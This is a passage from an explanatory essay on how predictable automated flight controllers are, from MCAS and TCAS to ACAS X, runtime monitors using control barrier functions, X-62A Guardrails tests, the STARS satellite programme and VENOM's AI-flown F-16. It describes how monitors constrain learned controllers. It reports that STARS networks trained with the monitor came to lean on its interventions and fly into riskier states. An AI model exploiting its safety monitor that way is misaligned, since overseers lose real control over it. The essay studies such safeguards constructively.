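Someone could reasonably object that the trouble lay elsewhere. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, writes that the disaster would not have happened without factors other than Boeing's role. A correctly calibrated sensor, a complete maintenance log or a crew that recognised the problem sooner could each have prevented the crash. The strongest evidence for this view is the flight the night before, when the machine was identical and everyone survived.

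But fixing some of these factors would have offered more protection than fixing others. A better log would have helped only that one aircraft, because the Ethiopian crash involved a different sensor fault and no such maintenance history. Comparing two sensors would have prevented both crashes without any action by the crews. If MCAS had had less authority and had not pushed the nose down repeatedly, it could still have acted on the false readings, but the pilots could probably have held the nose up while they worked out what was wrong.

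The objection is stronger for safety assessment. Boeing chose a single sensor based on the "major" rating, which in turn rested on its assumptions about pilots. This approach was common. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA published months before the first crash, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) wrote that safety assurance relied on handing authority from an automated function to a human. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the MAX complied with the regulations, and took that as proof that the regulations needed fixing.

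Still, the assessment and the decision space are hard to separate, because designers use the assessment to decide how much authority is safe. In a more realistic assessment of MCAS, they would have asked how far the stabilizer could move in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds that a successful crew needed to find the cutout switches. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 4.2 degrees from neutral in about 16 seconds of movement.

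Qantas 72 is harder to blame on giving the machine too much authority, because pilots do need protection from a stall and a weaker nose-down push might not provide it. The fault lay in how the computers filtered their data, so a list of the machine's conditions and actions would have looked sensible to a reviewer. To catch such a fault, engineers also have to check what the machine will do when each input is wrong, including when the errors come 1.2 seconds apart.

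## Controllers that compute or learn their choices

Engineers wrote the logic of MCAS and of the A330's protections as rules, so a pilot with the full description and the same sensor data could have worked out what either would do. Some newer controllers have no such description, because their designers specify which outcomes are good or bad and a computer calculates, or learns by trial and error, what to do in each situation. Traffic collision avoidance shows how this change affects pilots, because its rule-based and computed systems choose from the same short list of commands.

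### How TCAS chooses by rule

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert helps the crew look for the other aircraft. If a collision seems likely, a resolution advisory tells them how fast to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS picks the advisory.

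TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep their current speed and direction, and calculates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures are below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning five seconds later to allow for the pilot's response. It chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation, then the weakest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough. In the paper's example, TCAS has chosen down and needs 400 feet of separation. Limiting or stopping the climb would not provide that much, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS advises that rate rather than 2,500.

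A pilot could follow that procedure on paper. The full system has many more rules, covering when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory, and when to issue none because the data on the other aircraft are poor. Even a small change to the rules needs extensive analysis, because its effects on collision risk and the number of alerts are hard to foresee. So a machine can follow written rules and still be difficult to predict. But pilots can learn the commands, which the designers kept simple enough to follow under stress.

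### Überlingen and the crews who do not comply

On most aircraft TCAS only advises, so its protection depends on how crews respond. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 when both did and both crews responded.

The two systems coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft the same way. One chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". This coordination worked on 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 converged at 36,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. But the air traffic controller was not part of that exchange. He told the Tupolev to descend, and seven seconds later its TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the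 Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crews had no common rule about whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. Procedures now give TCAS advisories priority. Once a crew reports that it is responding to one, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others.

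The accident also exposed a weakness in the TCAS logic, which relied on a single predicted future. It predicted that the Tupolev would soon be climbing, but the aircraft was descending. Katz and colleagues count this reliance on one prediction among the factors in the collision.

Pilots often don't respond to TCAS as its designers expected, even when the command is simple and familiar. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) used radar recordings to report how US crews responded to advisories to climb. Only 13 percent responded as promptly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63 percent went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24 percent went the opposite way. Some of that last group had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the climb unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure distrust alone.

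### How ACAS X computes its choice

By the 2010s, TCAS was giving many needless alerts in crowded airspace, and its rules were hard to adapt. The FAA began supporting a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). It stores a large table of scores for every available advisory in every situation, and picks the one with the best score. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS.

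Each situation in this table combines the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. Just 20 values for each of the four numerical quantities give 160,000 combinations, before counting the previous advisories. The table is too large for a pilot to memorise, and engineers did not write its entries one by one.

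A computer fills it in by dynamic programming, which means starting at the moment of a possible collision and working backwards. An example with invented numbers shows the method. Let a collision cost 10,000 points and an advisory cost 10. At the last moment when a climb can still help, the other aircraft is level with this one. Saying nothing leaves a 10 percent chance of collision, and advising a climb leaves 1 percent:

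cost of saying nothing = 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000

cost of advising a climb = 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 110

The climb is cheaper, so the computer records 110 as the cost of being in that situation. It then moves several seconds earlier. Advising a climb now leaves a collision risk of only 0.2 percent, so it costs 10 + 20 = 30. Waiting costs nothing if the other aircraft drifts clear by itself, and 110 if it doesn't:

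| Chance that the other aircraft drifts clear | Cost of advising now | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 0.20 × 110 = 22 | Wait |
| 50% | 30 | 0.50 × 110 = 55 | Advise a climb |

The computer repeats this for every situation and every earlier moment until the table is complete. In flight, sensor errors prevent the system from determining the aircraft's exact situation, so it averages the penalties over the possible situations, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

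This explains why the commands stay familiar while their timing becomes harder to foresee. In both rows of the example, the crew would see another aircraft at their own height and the same distance away. The advisory may come now or several seconds later, depending on a probability that the crew cannot see, which the computer took from a model of how aircraft move. In a simplified version with only three actions, Katz and colleagues show that waiting can be best when two aircraft fly level at almost the same height, because it isn't yet clear which will end up above the other.

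The same simplified version also gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. So the lack of an advisory can mean that there is no danger, that the system is waiting, or that it is too late. The separate traffic alert should at least warn a crew that another aircraft is near.

Designers can make a computed controller less surprising by penalizing surprising commands. ACAS X penalizes strengthening an advisory or reversing it, for example by telling a crew to descend after telling them to climb. Its designers also counted how often it directed aircraft to cross each other's altitude, since pilots lose trust in a system that does this frequently. Penalties make surprising commands rarer, but they don't help a crew predict when the next one will come.

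ACAS X also models pilots' responses more realistically than TCAS, using a range of possible delays instead of assuming a response after five seconds. If a pilot had a 20 percent chance of responding in each second, the average delay would be five seconds, but about 11 percent of pilots would still not have responded after ten. A table computed with a range of delays accounts for these slower pilots.

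The developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, then flew 279 scripted encounters and tested it for nine months on ordinary flights across the United States. Those flights checked whether crews found the alerts acceptable, which is easier to establish than whether crews could predict them. To find out whether replacing TCAS's rules made the system's actions harder to predict, researchers could ask pilots in a simulator what TCAS, and then ACAS X, would do next.

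### Who flies the advisory

On most airliners, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the advisory by hand. Since 2009, beginning with the A380, Airbus has also offered an autopilot mode that flies it. The choice between the two affects how much a surprising advisory matters. A pilot flying by hand sees the advisory before the aircraft moves and can refuse it, as the Tupolev's crew did. An autopilot removes the delay and the refusals, but the pilot may not notice an unexpected advisory until the aircraft moves.

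For drones, whose pilots are on the ground, a standards committee defines automated collision avoidance as a response to the advisory without pilot input. Scheff (2018), in *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, a review of requirements for NASA, divides the task into steps. The system receives the advisory, notifies the remote pilot of the coming manoeuvre, allows time to intervene "if appropriate", flies the manoeuvre while the pilot monitors it, and signals when it has finished. The third step is awkward because any time allowed for a veto reduces the time left to avoid the other aircraft.

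Getting back on course is a separate decision. Airline crews do it themselves, but a drone may need software for it. Turning back too early could also create a second conflict. Scheff therefore lists further steps in which the system confirms that the danger has passed, tells the pilot how it will return, and again gives the pilot time to intervene. Companies developing such systems told him that they lacked firm performance requirements.

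Fighter pilots have less time for this. Hobbs and colleagues mention an automatic air collision avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres, while the F-16's ground-collision system has only one. A pilot could learn all nine but would still have to guess which one the software would choose against a particular opponent.

### Limits on a controller nobody can predict

ACAS X chooses from commands that pilots know, but a neural network that flies the aircraft directly may have no list of manoeuvres to choose from, and engineers can't test every command it might give. They can still use such a controller with runtime assurance, in which a monitor corrects the controller's unsafe commands, as Auto GCAS corrects a pilot's.

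The monitor does not depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller.

To set a limit, designers write a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x. The safe set contains every state in which

h(x) ≥ 0

The value of h is the margin that remains, and h = 0 is the edge. The monitor cannot simply wait for the edge, because a vehicle that arrives there at speed will cross it. It therefore also limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

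dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The vehicle may approach the edge quickly when the margin is large, but the permitted speed of approach falls as the margin shrinks and is zero at the edge. The function h is a control barrier function if there is always an available command that satisfies this condition.

Suppose a vehicle is 500 metres from an obstacle and must stay at least 100 metres away. Its margin is 400 metres. If α is 0.2 per second, the margin may shrink by no more than 0.2 × 400 = 80 metres per second, so the vehicle may not close on the obstacle faster than that. The limit tightens as it gets nearer:

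| Distance from the obstacle | Margin, h | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 400 m | 80 m/s |
| 300 m | 200 m | 40 m/s |
| 150 m | 50 m | 10 m/s |
| 100 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

The monitor then changes the controller's command as little as possible. Let u be the command that it sends to the vehicle, and u_desired the one that the controller asked for:

choose u to minimise |u − u_desired|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

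At 500 metres from the obstacle, the monitor limits the closing speed to 80 metres per second. It leaves a command of 60 unchanged and reduces a command of 100 to 80. If the controller commands 100 toward the obstacle and 30 sideways, the monitor allows 80 and 30, because moving sideways does not reduce the margin at that moment.

The vehicle must also be able to brake hard enough to stay within the speed limit. Following the limit down from 80 metres per second requires braking at 0.2 × 80 = 16 metres per second squared, which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. A vehicle that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared would need 640 metres to stop, but it has only 400 before it breaks the distance limit. The designer could lower α to 0.11, which reduces the highest speed at 500 metres to 44 metres per second and the required braking to just under 5 metres per second squared. Alternatively,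 the designer could build the stopping distance into h. Either way, the guarantee depends on how accurately the designer has modelled the vehicle.

Auto GCAS "latches", in Hobbs and colleagues' terminology, meaning that it replaces the whole command until the path ahead is clear. A filter that makes only the smallest change needed for safety interrupts much less, and it stops changing commands as soon as the requested ones are safe. But the operator has no clear moment of takeover to notice, because the vehicle just responds a little less than commanded, and control can shift back and forth many times in a minute.

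### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for autonomy research. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 that tested limits on the aircraft's g load, altitude and position. A human pilot stood in for the unreliable controller by trying to break the limits.

The system, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command instead of searching for the smallest change, which takes less computing. The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts how that turn would go from the aircraft's present state, and gives the backup more weight as the turn comes closer to breaking a limit:

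command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The weight λ is near 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 at the edge, and β sets how sharply it rises. Suppose the pilot holds the stick so as to roll at 20 degrees per second toward a forbidden area, while the backup would roll at 10 degrees per second away from it. With the margin measured in seconds and β at 0.2 per second, both invented for the example, the result is:

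| Margin | λ | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.02 | Rolls toward the area at about 19.5° per second |
| 5 s | 0.37 | Rolls toward it at about 9° per second |
| 1 s | 0.82 | Rolls away at about 4.6° per second |
| 0 s | 1.00 | Rolls away at 10° per second |

The pilot makes the same input in every row, so λ works like a mode with infinitely many settings, most of which an on/off light could not show. A gauge for λ would show the pilot how much of each command was getting through.

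Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights:

| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| g load | 0.2 to 4 g | The pilot asked for far more than 4 g, and the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | The aircraft stayed inside, but bounced gently as the pilot kept pushing against the limit |
| Position | A virtual fence | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward it |
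| All three together | A fence, an altitude floor and 4 g | The aircraft banked to 75 degrees to avoid the fence, gave control back when the pilot turned away, and stopped a second attempt |

The aircraft exceeded the g limit because the software limited the command rather than the load, and used a simple model of how the aircraft responds. The bouncing occurred because λ rose and fell as the pilot and the backup gave opposing commands. The researchers could have reduced it by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limits. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

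Fourteen successes are a small sample, and by the 3/n rule, the true failure rate in tests like these could still be about one in five. Guardrails could also keep the aircraft within every limit it enforced while a danger that those limits didn't cover was growing. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

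The Test Pilot School flew the X-62A again in April 2026 with an outside company's software and with improved rules for keeping an autonomous vehicle within limits that its users set. The school's announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire), gives no figures for how well the rules worked.

### Letting the operator set the limits

Operators may trust limits more if they can set them. F-16 pilots can already do this in a simple way, since Auto GCAS has a normal setting and one with smaller buffers for low flying. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a satellite research programme that went much further. In STARS, a neural network steers one spacecraft around another to inspect it. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying many actions in simulation and receiving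 rewards for good results.

A runtime monitor can enforce 14 limits on the spacecraft, including keeping a safe distance, slowing down on approach, saving fuel, keeping the battery charged, and not pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. In a mock-up of the control screen, the operator can drag the limits into order of priority, type in values, or switch individual limits off. The order matters because the monitor may have to give up one limit to keep another. For example, the attitude that best charges the battery might point a camera at the Sun.

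It was easier to let operators restrict the network's actions than direct them. The researchers had also hoped to let operators adjust the network's goals during a mission, for example by giving fuel more weight. That technique wasn't ready, so the operator chooses among networks trained beforehand with different priorities. Once a network is running, the operator has little control over its individual actions except by overriding it with scripted commands.

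The mock-up therefore has other features to help operators anticipate what the network will do. Before the mission, it shows several courses of action and the path the spacecraft is expected to follow in each. A timeline is meant to show when the monitor intervened and why. It could also help an operator notice that the network keeps running into its limits, which might mean that its training did not cover the situation.

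Hobbs and colleagues leave tests with operators to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the screen improves trust or how well that trust matches the system's capabilities. Fourteen adjustable limits could also cause confusion. Like a pilot who forgets the off switch, an operator could switch off one limit for a single manoeuvre and forget to turn it back on. The other 13 would still be working, which would make the system look protected.

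The programme also found that networks trained with the monitor switched on could come to rely on its interventions and fly into riskier states. To prevent this, the researchers had to penalise the network for each intervention during training. Lyons and colleagues worried that Auto GCAS might make pilots bolder in much the same way. The effect is easier to correct in a network than in a pilot, because engineers can change the network's rewards and retrain it.

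### An F-16 with an AI agent at the controls

In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a programme run by the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the modified F-16s had begun flying in June to check that the new equipment was safe. Earlier tests had shown that an AI agent could fight at close range, but they used the X-62A, a one-off experimental aircraft. The VENOM aircraft are converted standard F-16s.

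According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, the agent can move the control surfaces and change the thrust. Unlike Auto GCAS, it has no set manoeuvre. Its simulated missions have included two-on-two air combat, where a predictable aircraft would be easier to shoot down, so its developers may want it to be hard for an opponent to predict.

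The agent's limits are broad. Before the tests began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight* reported that the limits were meant to keep the agent's commands from damaging the aircraft or exceeding what the pilot's body can take. They protect the pilot, but the pilot cannot use them to predict whether the next command will be a climb or a hard left turn.

The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). This makes it clear who has authority, unlike the blended control on the X-62A. But a pilot who takes over mid-manoeuvre may get an aircraft that is steeply banked and pulling several g, whereas Auto GCAS returns it with the wings level. A display of the agent's planned path over the next few seconds would probably be more useful to the VENOM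 pilot than a list of limits.

### What the limits leave open

An operator who knows a machine's limits knows what it will not do, but can predict what it will do only when the limits rule out nearly everything else. Auto GCAS's limits leave a single manoeuvre, and ACAS Xa's leave a handful of climbs and descents. By contrast, an aircraft that must stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, on one side of a fence and below 4 g can still climb, dive, turn or fly straight, so a pilot could know all three limits and be unable to predict which it will do next.

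Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they prove things about software. A safety property says that something bad will never happen, and a liveness property says that something good will eventually happen. Researchers at Stanford, working with the STARS team, proved one property of each kind for a small neural network that docks a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions. From anywhere in a defined region, the spacecraft would eventually dock, and it would never dock too fast. An operator would know much more about this network than just its limits, but not which path it would take or how long it would need. The method also works only for small networks and fairly simple motion.

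Engineers can sometimes prove statements about individual choices as well. Some versions of ACAS X compress the cost table into a neural network, and Katz and colleagues describe checking that such a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other is below. A pilot can use a rule like that without knowing anything about the network. Proving the few rules that matter most to operators may make a computed controller more predictable than explaining the whole table would.

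How well people need to predict the machine's behavior depends on their job. The pilot of another aircraft may need to know only that the machine will stay within its limits, but a safety pilot who might have to take over in two seconds needs to know what it is about to do. Limits can also fail to contain the machine, as they did in the Georgia Tech study when the software could find no safe command.

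Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, often have even weaker limits. A developer may tell an agent to change files in only one folder, but whether it does so depends on the agent. Enforcing the limit requires separate software that blocks changes anywhere else, much as Guardrails held the X-62A away from its fence whatever the pilot did. That would keep the agent to the permitted folder, but the user still wouldn't know which files there it was going to change.
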